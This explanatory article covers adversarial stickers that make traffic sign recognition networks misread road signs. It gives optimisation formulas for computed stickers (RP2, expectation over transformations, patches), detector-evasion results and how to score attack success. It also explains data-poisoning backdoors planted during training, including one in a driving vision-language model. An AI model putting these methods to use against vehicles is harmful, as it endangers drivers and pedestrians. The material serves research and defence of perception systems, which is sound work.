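# Adversarial stickers on road signs: how specific triggers work and why testing misses them

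## How a car reads road signs and how a sticker can mislead it

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is the part of a car's software that finds and identifies road signs in camera images. Most current systems use neural networks, which learn what each sign looks like from thousands of labelled photographs instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly shown that a specially designed sticker can make such a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, although any driver would still recognise the stop sign. Most other stickers of the same size do not change the result, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find one that does. Someone can make such a sticker by computing a pattern that fools an ordinary network, or can tamper with the network during training so that it responds to a pattern chosen in advance.

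Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund (2012), in *Vision-Based Traffic Sign Detection and Analysis for Intelligent Driver Assistance Systems*, found speed limit readers in top-of-the-line cars and little else. Sign reading has since become ordinary equipment. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 used windscreen cameras for traffic sign recognition. In the European Union, every new vehicle registered since 7 July 2024 must have intelligent speed assistance, according to Noerr's *Advanced vehicle systems* (2024). This system shows the driver the current limit and either warns about speeding or holds the speed down. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), it may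 use cameras, maps or both, but a numerical road sign takes precedence over anything stored in the car, so a correct map does not guarantee protection against a misread sign. The driver remains responsible for obeying the real limit.

### From camera frame to dashboard

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records a series of frames, and the sign is tiny in the early ones. The research car used for the main German data set took 25 frames a second, each 1,360 by 1,024 pixels, and the smallest signs in its pictures are 15 pixels across. At that distance, a sticker one fifth as wide as the sign is only three pixels wide.

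A detector searches the whole frame and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, does this in two stages. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes its three sub-networks. One turns the frame into a map of visual features, another proposes rectangles that may hold something of interest, and the third sorts each rectangle into a type of sign or "not a traffic sign". One-stage detectors such as YOLO produce boxes and labels in a single pass, which makes them faster.

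A classifier receives a crop that already contains one sign, scaled to a fixed size such as 48 by 48 pixels, and returns one score per type of sign. The scores add up to 1, like probabilities, and the type with the highest score becomes the label. If "stop" gets 0.55 and "speed limit 45" gets 0.30, the label is "stop". To change it, an attacker only has to make "speed limit 45" score slightly higher than "stop".

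A sticker can make a detector miss a road sign altogether, but a classifier that knows only road signs has to pick one of them, so a sticker can only change which one it picks. Some of the best-known results cover only classifiers. For example, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) cropped the pictures by hand before giving them to the network. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, rates detectors as harder to attack because the attacker has to fool the detector in several boxes at different scales.

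A car usually relies on more than one camera frame to decide which sign to show the driver. Møgelmose and colleagues explain that the simplest kind of tracking accepts a sign only after it has appeared in several consecutive frames, since a candidate that appears once is usually noise. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to classify about every tenth frame and take a majority vote. Cars on sale add other rules. When Wang and colleagues drove four recent models past signs, the three that could read speed limits showed the new limit only when the car was halfway past the sign, which is where the limit starts. One model kept its stop symbol lit until the car had passed the stop sign, whatever the camera detected in the meantime. Three of the four held a detected sign in memory in this way. To mislead the car, a sticker therefore has to fool the network and still have an effect after the car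 applies these rules to the network's outputs.

### Two data sets and one percentage

Most experiments on sign reading use one of two public image collections. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) holds 51,840 photographs in 43 classes. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, took them from about ten hours of daytime video. They kept 30 images of each physical sign, from distant and coarse to close and often blurred, because a car slowly approaching a stop sign would otherwise fill the collection with near-copies of it. Each picture shows one sign and very little around it, so GTSRB is suitable for testing classifiers but not detectors. For detectors, the same institute, the Institut für Neuroinformatik, published *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, which has 900 full scenes, each containing zero to six signs.

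LISA is the American counterpart. Møgelmose and colleagues assembled it because public collections of US signs were lacking. UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* lists 47 types of sign and 7,855 annotated signs on 6,610 video frames, the smallest of them 6 by 6 pixels. Møgelmose, Liu and Trivedi later almost doubled the collection in *Detection of US Traffic Signs* (2015). It has very few examples of some types, and Eykholt and colleagues trained on only the 17 most common. They also replaced the German stop signs in GTSRB with US ones because they had no German stop sign to experiment on, so their "German" network was trained on signs from both countries.

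Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. The network must not have seen these images in training. For GTSRB, Stallkamp and colleagues also kept all 30 photographs of each physical sign in the same set, either training or test, so that a network cannot score by recalling a particular signpost. The best entry in their 2011 competition, a committee of neural networks, labeled 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly, making about 68 errors. Human volunteers averaged 98.84%, or roughly 147 errors on the same images.

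One overexposed right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the machine's errors, and graffiti and reflections caused a few others. So the test includes some damage, but only as much as happened to be on German roads in 2010. The overall percentage is an average over the kinds of picture in the set, weighted by how often each kind occurs, so a sticker that appears on none of the test signs cannot affect it.

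### Three ways to misread the same stop sign

Suppose now that the stop sign has a mark on it and the network answers "speed limit". The mark may be ordinary damage or graffiti. It may be a computed sticker, a pattern that somebody found by optimisation against an unaltered network. Or it may be a planted trigger, a pattern that the network learned during training to answer with a chosen wrong label; the literature also calls this a backdoor or a trojan. (The plain word "trigger" covers both of the deliberate kinds.) The three differ in what somebody had to control beforehand:

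| Cause | The sign | The training data | The network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damage | Weather, wear or a vandal with no interest in cars | Honest | Honest |
| Computed sticker | The attacker puts the sticker on it | Honest | Honest, but the attacker must know it, query it or have a stand-in for it |
| Planted trigger | The attacker puts the chosen mark on it | The attacker adds mislabelled examples or runs the whole training | Altered by that training |

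Even without an attacker, signs fade, collect dirt and get bent. Each of these takes the image further from what the network learned and does real but scattered harm. In a control test, Gu and colleagues digitally pasted a plain yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto the signs in their test images and showed them to a detector whose training had not been tampered with. It read 81.3% of the marked stop signs correctly, against 87.8% without the square. For speed limit signs, accuracy fell further, from 88.3% to 72.6%. An arbitrary sticker can therefore do some harm, though the detector still labelled most of the marked signs correctly. The European rules on speed assistance mention vandalised and manipulated signs among those the systems will meet, but the approval tests use only uncovered signs without significant damage.

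An attacker using a computed sticker never touches the car or its software. A program starts with a pattern, measures how the network's scores respond, and repeatedly adjusts the pattern until the wrong label scores highest. The design depends on the network's weaknesses, so the attacker has only limited control over its appearance. In their 2017 experiment, though, Eykholt and colleagues confined the pattern to black and white patches that look like graffiti, which a human inspector could easily mistake for ordinary vandalism. Security researchers call this kind of attack evasion, meaning an attack on a finished model.

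A planted trigger reverses the order, since the attacker picks the mark first and training then makes the network respond to it. Gu and colleagues used a yellow Post-it note, among other marks, and noted that being free to choose the mark could make a trigger less noticeable than a computed pattern. In their scenario, a customer sends a network design to an outside firm for training, measures the returned model's accuracy on a private test set, and accepts the model if the accuracy is high enough. The attacker never sees the test set but doesn't need to, as long as the network behaves well on unmarked signs. A customer who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it runs a similar risk. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data the finished model receives, which here means the physical road sign.

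Testing the same marked sign on a second network, one that someone else trained without a planted trigger, helps to tell the causes apart. Heavy dirt will probably cause errors in both networks. A planted trigger should affect the second network no more than any other sticker of its size, as happened with the yellow square in the control test. A computed sticker may or may not keep working.

### Kinds of attack, and how to count a success

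A sticker transfers when it is computed on one network and also works on another. Transfer matters when an attacker cannot see inside the target network. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the network, including its internal values, and can calculate how every pixel affects every score. An attacker with black-box access has at most the network's answers. NIST also recognises grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. The software in a production car is close to a pure black box, because manufacturers do not publish it and, as Wang and colleagues note, there is no general method for reconstructing it. Attackers therefore usually compute the sticker on a substitute network to which they have full access and hope that it transfers. It sometimes does, and one explanation NIST reports is that separately trained networks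 tend to learn partly the same boundaries between classes.

Attacks also differ in the error they are meant to cause. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) adds two types that concern the presence of a sign. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that is not there, for instance on a poster. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes harmless signs and logos altered so that a recognition system took them for traffic signs.

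Attack success rate puts a number on all this. Eykholt and colleagues photograph the sign twice from each distance and angle, once clean and once with the sticker. They then throw out every pair in which the network already got the clean photograph wrong, because the sticker deserves no credit for those errors. In symbols, with f for the network, y for the true label and y* for the label the attacker wants:

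attack success rate = (pairs with f(clean) = y and f(stickered) = y*) ÷ (pairs with f(clean) = y)

For an untargeted attack the condition on the stickered photograph becomes f(stickered) ≠ y.

In an invented set of 50 pairs, the network reads the clean stop sign correctly in 40. Among those 40, it reads the stickered sign as "speed limit 45" in 30, as "yield" in 4 and as "stop" in 6. The targeted success rate is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, and the untargeted rate is 34 ÷ 40, or 85%. In 5 of the 10 pairs these rates leave out, the network also reads the stickered sign as "speed limit 45". *Rogue Signs* divides the frames read as the target by all frames, which gives 35 ÷ 50, or 70%. That rule suits the paper's subject, because a harmless logo has no correct traffic sign label. But the same photographs give three different percentages, so comparing papers means little without checking which rule each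 one used.

All three figures are based on individual photographs, but a driver meets a sign once per approach. Wang and colleagues therefore judge success by whether, on each approach, the car showed the right sign when the driver needed it. If the car stores its detections, the six good readings in the example might be enough to light the stop symbol and keep it lit, and an attack with an 85% success rate would then have failed. This storage helps an appearing attack, because a single false detection can stay on the display until the car has driven past.

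## Stickers computed to fool an unaltered classifier

An attacker with white-box access to a trained network can calculate how making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would change the score of a chosen wrong label. Together, these values form the gradient. Training also uses gradients, but it adjusts the network's weights, while the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture. This often works almost perfectly on a digital image, but a sticker on a road sign has to keep working after printing has changed its colours and as a camera approaches it from changing distances and angles.

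### From printed pictures to patches

Early research fed altered images straight into the network as files. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, put them on paper. Their quickest method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction makes the correct label less likely:

altered image = X + ε · sign(gradient of J(X, y))

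X is the image, y is its correct label, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the network's score for y falls. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε never exceeded 16 in the printed tests, so the change looks like faint noise at most. The researchers printed clean and altered pictures, photographed the sheets from roughly straight on with a phone, and gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3, a network that sorts everyday pictures into 1,000 classes. With ε at 16, the network labelled 36.4% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 79.8% of the clean ones.

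A finer method, which altered the image in many small steps towards the network's least likely label, fooled the network more often on screen but much less often in print. The network classified only 1.0% of the digital images correctly, compared with 60.0% of photographs of the printed images, which was not far below the 71.1% for clean pictures. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the method's reliance on subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which printing and photography destroy.

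Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the distortions into the calculation. At each step their program draws a random sample of transformations, such as rotations, changes of size and brightness, and camera noise. It applies them to the current picture, averages the gradients, and adjusts the picture accordingly. The goal is to maximise

average over t of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

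where x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, t a random transformation, and P the probability that the network gives to the wrong label y*. The distance d measures how different the two pictures look, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the attack.

The logarithm steers the program towards patterns that work from every viewpoint. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.5 from both. The average logarithms are about −2.36 and −0.69, so the second pattern scores higher.

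Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images in this way and tested each under 1,000 fresh random transformations. On average, the network gave the target label in 96.4% of cases. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the network labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball that it labelled "espresso" in 59 of 100. It always recognised the unaltered prints. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the image, so greater viewing robustness (how well a trigger keeps working as distance, angle and light change) tends to make the pattern more visible.

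Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced a small part of the picture with a patch instead of changing the picture subtly. They averaged over backgrounds and positions when computing the patch so that a single printed copy would work in any scene. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% once the patch lay beside the banana. As a control, they pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into the test images at the same sizes. It fooled the classifier far less often than the computed patches did, so the effect does not come merely from showing the network a toaster.

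"Adversarial Patch" argues that a classifier learns to pick out the most conspicuous object because it has to give a whole scene one label, and that the patch works because it is more conspicuous to the classifier than any real object. If this is right, a detector, which labels objects separately, should label the patch a toaster and still find the banana.

### What each term of RP2 does

Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, is the method behind the black and white patches on Eykholt and colleagues' stop signs, and Wang and colleagues later tried it on cars on sale. In an earlier version of the Eykholt paper, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, set out to find the pattern δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

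λ · ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

M is a mask, a grid with ones where the pattern may appear and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying δ by M erases the pattern outside the permitted area. An attacker can alter a sign but not the trees and sky behind it, and the mask handles this limit, which Kurakin's method does not. A mask covering the whole octagon produces a poster to lay over the sign, which looks like a faded stop sign. A mask made of a few separate blocks produces stickers, and the researchers shaped some of these blocks like graffiti and others like abstract art.

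The term λ · ‖M·δ‖ penalises large changes, so a higher λ produces a fainter pattern. A lower λ allows stronger contrasts, which the camera captures more reliably.

The non-printability score (NPS) rises when the pattern uses colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Evtimov and colleagues borrowed it from earlier work on printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition.

In the last term, each xᵢ is an image of the sign. Many are real photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and the program adds some artificial variation, for instance in brightness. Tᵢ turns and resizes the pattern so that it lies on the sign in image i as a real sticker would. The network f then scores the result, and the loss J is small when f gives the attacker's label y* a high score. Averaging over the images serves the same purpose as Athalye's average over transformations,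 but here real photographs supply much of the variation. The RP2 group argued that an attack based only on artificial distortions can miss subtleties of the physical world.

### Fifteen views of a stop sign

The group attacked two classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN is a small network with three layers that detect local patterns in the image and one that combines them into scores for 17 types of American sign. It was trained on 4,083 images, including 500 of stop signs and 114 of signs for a speed limit of 45, and labelled 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on the modified German collection, labelled 95.7% of its unaltered test images correctly. It also labelled 99.4% of the group's own 181 photographs of stop signs correctly, so a general weakness on stop signs cannot explain its mistakes on stickered ones.

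The camera stood at 15 combinations of distance and angle: five angles at 5 feet (0°, 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°), three at 10 feet, two each at 15 and 20 feet, and a straight-on view at 25, 30 and 40 feet. Both networks also classified every tenth frame of video from a phone on a moving car, which approached the sign on a straight track from about 250 feet at up to 20 miles an hour. LISA-CNN recognised the clean stop sign in all 15 views and in every sampled frame of the clean drive-by video.

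| Altered stop sign | Network | Target label | Fixed views | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | Not reported |
| Art stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| Art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

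With one photograph per view, a single photograph is worth 6.67 percentage points, and the decimals in these rates suggest more precision than the experiment had. The scores behind the rates are more informative. These are the five views in which the graffiti stickers missed their target:

| View | Highest score | Second highest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 feet, 0° | Stop, 0.40 | Speed limit 45, 0.27 |
| 5 feet, 15° | Stop, 0.40 | Yield, 0.26 |
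| 5 feet, 45° | Yield, 0.21 | Stop, 0.20 |
| 5 feet, 60° | Stop, 0.39 | Yield, 0.19 |
| 10 feet, 30° | Stop, 0.34 | Speed limit 45, 0.26 |

Four of the five failures were at 5 feet. At that distance the stickers produced the target reading only at 30°, with a score of just 0.25. At 45° the network read "yield", so the graffiti stickers succeeded in 11 of the 15 views if any misreading counts. From 10 feet outwards they produced the target reading in nine of ten views, usually with scores between 0.5 and 0.7. Evtimov and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stickers may not have matched the intended regions of the sign. In any case, reading a stop sign correctly from 5 feet away is of little use to a car.

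The art stickers also succeeded only narrowly in some of their 15 views. At 5 feet and 45°, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a score of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. On GTSRB-CNN the scores were mostly above 0.85, but the failures followed no obvious pattern. At 15° the attack worked from 5 feet, failed from 10 and 15 feet, and worked again from 20 feet with a score of 0.97. At 15 feet the network gave "stop" a score of 0.90, about as high as its score for "speed limit 80" in most other views.

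The group also tried a right-turn warning sign, using a mask that covered only the arrow and a higher λ to keep the change faint. LISA-CNN classified it as a stop sign in 11 of 15 views (73.33%) and misclassified the other four too, three of them as "added lane", a similar-looking warning sign. The winning label's score was low in every view, and only 0.13 in one.

At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 40 feet in about 0.9 seconds, so the 15 fixed views cover only the very end of an approach. This makes the drive-by videos the better test for driving, though they were also limited to a straight track and low speeds.

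All these results relied on handmade crops that matched the ones the program had used to compute the pattern. When Evtimov and colleagues used partly random crops that still contained most of the sign, the art stickers' targeted success fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still misclassified the sign in 90% of cases, and GTSRB-CNN in 100%. Loose cropping therefore reduced the attacker's control over which wrong label came out much more than it reduced the ability to cause an error.

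### The dispute over detectors

A car has to find a sign in an uncropped image. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 group's photographs and videos. Both found the stop sign in every photograph printed in the RP2 paper. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they considered the effect too strong to need statistics. They had already reported similar results for signs they printed themselves in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017).

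They had several reasons to expect this. Cropping a sign to its edges and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the 15 views may have been less varied than they look. A detector draws its own boxes imprecisely, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage shifted and at different scales. An attacker has relatively few pixels to alter in a crop of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each prediction in the version of YOLO they describe uses at least 64 by 64.

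Lu and colleagues also raised a theoretical puzzle. Misread images must be rare among those a network normally receives, or its test accuracy would be low. Yet an optimiser can find one close to almost any image, so they pictured the errors as thin bubbles or tubes running through the space of images. A sticker that works over a range of distances and two viewing angles would instead require a continuous three-dimensional sheet of errors. Training on many views of each object might produce such a sheet, because it teaches the network to treat those views alike, even when it is wrong. Lu and colleagues thought it simpler to suppose that close cropping had removed the variation between views, so that no sheet was needed.

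The test by Lu and colleagues was limited because RP2 had computed its patterns on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, not on either detector. It therefore measured whether the patterns transferred between models as much as whether detectors could resist them. Neither detector could have output "speed limit 45", because both had learned their labels from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs whose 80 classes include stop signs but not speed limits. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet built a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

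That stopped being true within months. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), the objectors presented a stop sign that Faster R-CNN missed, although it needed very large changes. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted RP2 to YOLO v2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. YOLO v2 divides the frame into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes in each, 1,805 in all, and it needs only one confident box to detect the sign. The new loss is therefore the highest stop sign probability in any box, and the program lowers it until no box reaches the detection threshold. Patterns from the first trials failed as soon as the sign moved within the frame, so the group also placed and rotated the sign at random in each round. They also replaced the size penalty with one on differences between neighbouring pixels, which gave smoother patterns that worked from further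 away.

The researchers filmed each altered sign from 30 feet away until it went out of view, then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, a detector they had not used to compute the stickers. The percentages are the share of frames in which the detector did not find a stop sign.

| Altered sign | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
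| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The paper gives no matching figures for a clean sign, so some of these misses may not have been caused by the pattern. This is a particular concern for the Faster R-CNN columns, because that version reported an object only at a confidence of 80% or more, which makes misses more likely. Even so, it missed the sign with stickers in fewer than one outdoor frame in five.

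Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, used a better control, a real stop sign beside each printed one. They attacked Faster R-CNN directly, averaging over random transformations and all the rectangles the detector proposed, and printed whole stop signs with only the red area changed. They then drove towards each pair in a parking lot from about 200 feet away. The detector found the real sign in every frame. Of the 405 frames showing a sign designed to be detected as a person, it labelled that sign "stop sign" in 1 and "person" in 190, and did not detect it in the other 214. It never recognised the printed signs of two other designs as stop signs. The confidence threshold was 30%, which makes an attack much harder than a threshold of 80% does.

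Indoors, the design aimed at "person" produced that label in 87% of 15 views. At a viewing angle of 60°, the detector recognised all three strong designs as stop signs. Chen and colleagues note that their program had not simulated slanted views. Three fainter designs did much worse, and the one aimed at "person" succeeded in only 13% of views.

The designs transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested seven other detectors, trained on the same collection, on the indoor photographs. With the untargeted design, six of them detected a stop sign in all 15 photographs and the seventh did so in 12. The "person" design transferred better, causing three of the seven to miss the stop sign in at least 11 photographs.

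So Lu and colleagues were right about the original RP2 signs, and right that close cropping made the attack look more effective than it was. Their broader suspicion, that a pattern might not survive the varied boxes and scales of a detector, was wrong for attackers with full access to the detector, at least over the distances and angles in these tests. The attacks in the two replies hid the sign or made the detector label it as something other than a road sign, but neither made a detector read "stop" as a speed limit. Both replies used general-purpose detectors.

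*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that the RP2 signs are far from subtle, and that computing one takes much more skill than putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing stop signs anyway. This is a fair point about the likely number of attacks, but it is less convincing about their effect on traffic. A missing or covered sign is obvious to human drivers, who may report it, whereas they can still read a stickered sign as a stop sign.

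### Results since 2024

Later work has made the patterns fainter or moved them to less conspicuous places. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the printing experiment of Kurakin and colleagues, but used photographs of the prints to guide the computation. In these tests, faint patterns computed without that guidance lost their effect when printed. The new patterns still worked, and in many cases the network misclassified every photographed picture, with pixel changes of at most 16 out of 255. The same patterns performed poorly as digital files because they exploited the printer and camera as well as the network, so a digital test can also miss a pattern that works on paper.

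*Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) compared four sticker attacks and found that a multi-sticker version of RP2 was the strongest, with stickers covering about 5% of the image. The tests were purely digital, and the researchers expect real stickers to work somewhat less well because of printing and placement errors. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (Etim and Szefer, 2025) looked for a single sticker that works on many different signs.

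In *The Outline of Deception* (December 2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues confined the pattern to a thin band along the edge of the sign, leaving the number or symbol in the middle untouched. The band covered less than 10% of the image on average. In digital tests on 265 images of Chinese signs, the attack's highest success rate over 100 rounds of optimisation ranged from 80% to 92% across four classifiers. Any wrong label counted as a success.

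For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15° to either side. All four networks recognised the clean prints in every photograph. The edge patterns fooled the network they were computed on, a version of GTSRB-CNN, in 78.3% of cases. They fooled the other three networks in 43.3% to 51.7% of cases, a high rate of transfer for a printed pattern, although the researchers had printed the samples that transferred best in digital tests. Success fell with distance even within this short range. The researchers cropped the photographs before classification, so the experiment left out the detector, an omission Lu and colleagues had objected to eight years earlier.

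### The missing random sticker

Evtimov and colleagues compared each altered sign only with a clean one. This comparison shows that the stickers caused the errors, but not that the errors required those particular stickers, because they did not test plain black and white rectangles of the same size in the same places. Without that control, the experiment cannot establish specificity, which would mean that only a very small share of the possible stickers would have had the same effect.

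The consistent target label is some evidence that the pattern mattered. LISA-CNN could have given any of 16 wrong labels, but with the art stickers it gave "speed limit 45" in all 15 views. If the stickers had merely covered up useful parts of the sign, the errors would probably have been more scattered. But a network can tend to give a sign the same wrong label however the sign is damaged, as the "added lane" readings of the right-turn sign suggest. Only a test with arbitrary stickers would show whether that was true of "speed limit 45". Gu and colleagues' plain yellow square caused errors, so random stickers would probably have caused at least a few here.

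A faded poster, graffiti and abstract art look nothing alike, but in the RP2 experiment all three made LISA-CNN output "speed limit 45", so the working patterns are not all close variants of one design. If anything, RP2 favours patterns whose near neighbours also work. No term in its sum penalises them, and a printed sticker never exactly matches the computed one, so a pattern that survives printing and changes of view must belong to a family of slightly different patterns that also work. That family could still be a minute fraction of all the stickers that fit the mask, and the experiment gives no estimate of that fraction.

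Related experiments only partly test whether computed stickers fool classifiers more than random or ordinary ones do. Kurakin and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks misread images with computed patterns far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much stronger. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) reports accuracy under both random and computed patches, but for everyday pictures rather than road signs. Chen and colleagues show four unusual stop signs from MS-COCO, including signs with ordinary graffiti and stickers. Their detector recognised all four, three with 99% confidence and one with 64%, but they picked the examples by hand, so the results don't measure how often it recognises such signs. Ji and colleagues compared their edge patterns with three other computed attacks but not with a random band of the same width, so their results don't show how much of the effect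 comes from covering the edge of the sign.

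## Stickers that work because the classifier was tampered with in training

A computed sticker exploits weaknesses that a network already has. An attacker who controls some or all of the training can instead create a weakness and choose almost any mark to trigger it. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this on road signs in 2017, using a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower.

### How mislabelled pictures teach a second rule

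Training treats wrong labels exactly like right ones. To plant a trigger, Gu and colleagues copied some of the training pictures, pasted a mark on each copy, gave the copies a wrong label and added them to the rest. This is called data poisoning. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the quantity that training then minimises as two sums:

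sum over clean images of J( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ) + sum over marked images of J( f(x′ⱼ), y* )

The symbols f, J and y* mean the same as in the RP2 formula, but here the program adjusts the weights instead of the picture. The first sum is the ordinary training loss, which is small when the network labels clean pictures correctly. The second is small when the network outputs y* for every marked picture. If a stop sign appears in the first sum with the label "stop", and again in the second with a yellow square and the label "speed limit", the network can make both sums small only if its output depends on the square.

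Without the clean pictures, the network could output y* every time. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, tested this on a model that takes a picture of a street scene and outputs a recommended driving action in words. They paired each picture of a trigger object with the same scene without the object. The trained model then output the attacker's action in at most about 1% of ordinary scenes. When they left out the pictures without the object, it did so in 96% to 100% of ordinary scenes. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) adds examples that nearly match the trigger to the training data, so that only the exact trigger works.

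Gu and colleagues picture the result as two networks, one that reads signs and one that detects the mark and can override the first. The customer specifies the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network, but training can find weights that make a single network do both jobs. They first tried this on handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger, and tested all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the marked digits did not receive the attacker's label. Marked pictures amounting to 10% of the training set were enough.

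The trigger can be a single pixel or an ordinary-looking object, because the network learns to respond to it through poisoned training. The mark only has to be visible to the network and rare on ordinary signs. If it were common, clean test pictures would activate the trigger and the customer might notice. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used for the trigger was dark in the clean digit images.

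The wrong labels can expose the attack, because anyone who looks through the training data may notice a stop sign labeled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, the attacker avoids this risk by marking only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. The network then learns to treat the mark as evidence for that class. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a clean-label attack that generates its pattern from a fixed formula, so the attacker doesn't need to train a stand-in network first.

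### A yellow square, a bomb and a flower

For the road sign experiment, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 American images and sorted the signs into three groups: stop signs, speed limits and warning signs. Their network was Faster R-CNN, so they tested a detector from the start, unlike the RP2 group. They pasted each trigger onto the sign digitally and scaled it to the sign's size, but could not tilt it to match signs seen from the side, because the data did not record the angle. For each of the three triggers they trained one network to read marked stop signs as speed limits and another to give any marked sign a random wrong label. These are the results for the first kind, in per cent:

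| Measure | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs read correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limits read correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs read correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Marked stop signs read as speed limits | Not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

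A customer who checked only average accuracy would have had little reason to reject any of these networks. The one with the flower trigger even scored slightly higher than the untampered one. The bomb network's average fell by 2.9 points, but its accuracy on speed limit signs fell by 12. The published averages are consistent with a test set of about 47% warning signs and 23% speed limit signs, where even a large drop in accuracy on speed limit signs, the smallest group, would barely change the average.

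Checking each group separately could therefore have exposed the bomb network. The other two networks also lost accuracy on speed limits, by 5.4 and 3.6 points, though a customer would find losses that small harder to interpret. In the outsourcing scenario, the customer has no untampered copy of the network to compare with and has to estimate the expected accuracy from experience or a simpler model.

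The earlier control test with the yellow square shows how much of the effect came from the training. The honest network still read 81.3% of the marked stop signs correctly, so it can have taken at most 18.7% of them for speed limits, compared with 90.3% for the tampered network. (In that test Gu and colleagues put the honest network's accuracy on clean stop signs at 87.8%, but only the 89.7% in the table above fits their average of 90.0%.)

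The contrast is even greater for the network trained to give random wrong labels. The square lowered the untampered network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and this tampered network's from 86.4% to 1.3%. Guessing among three groups would be right about a third of the time, so a score of 1.3% suggests that the network still identified the sign and then gave a wrong label, as it had been trained to do. Gu and colleagues report no matching control for the bomb or the flower.

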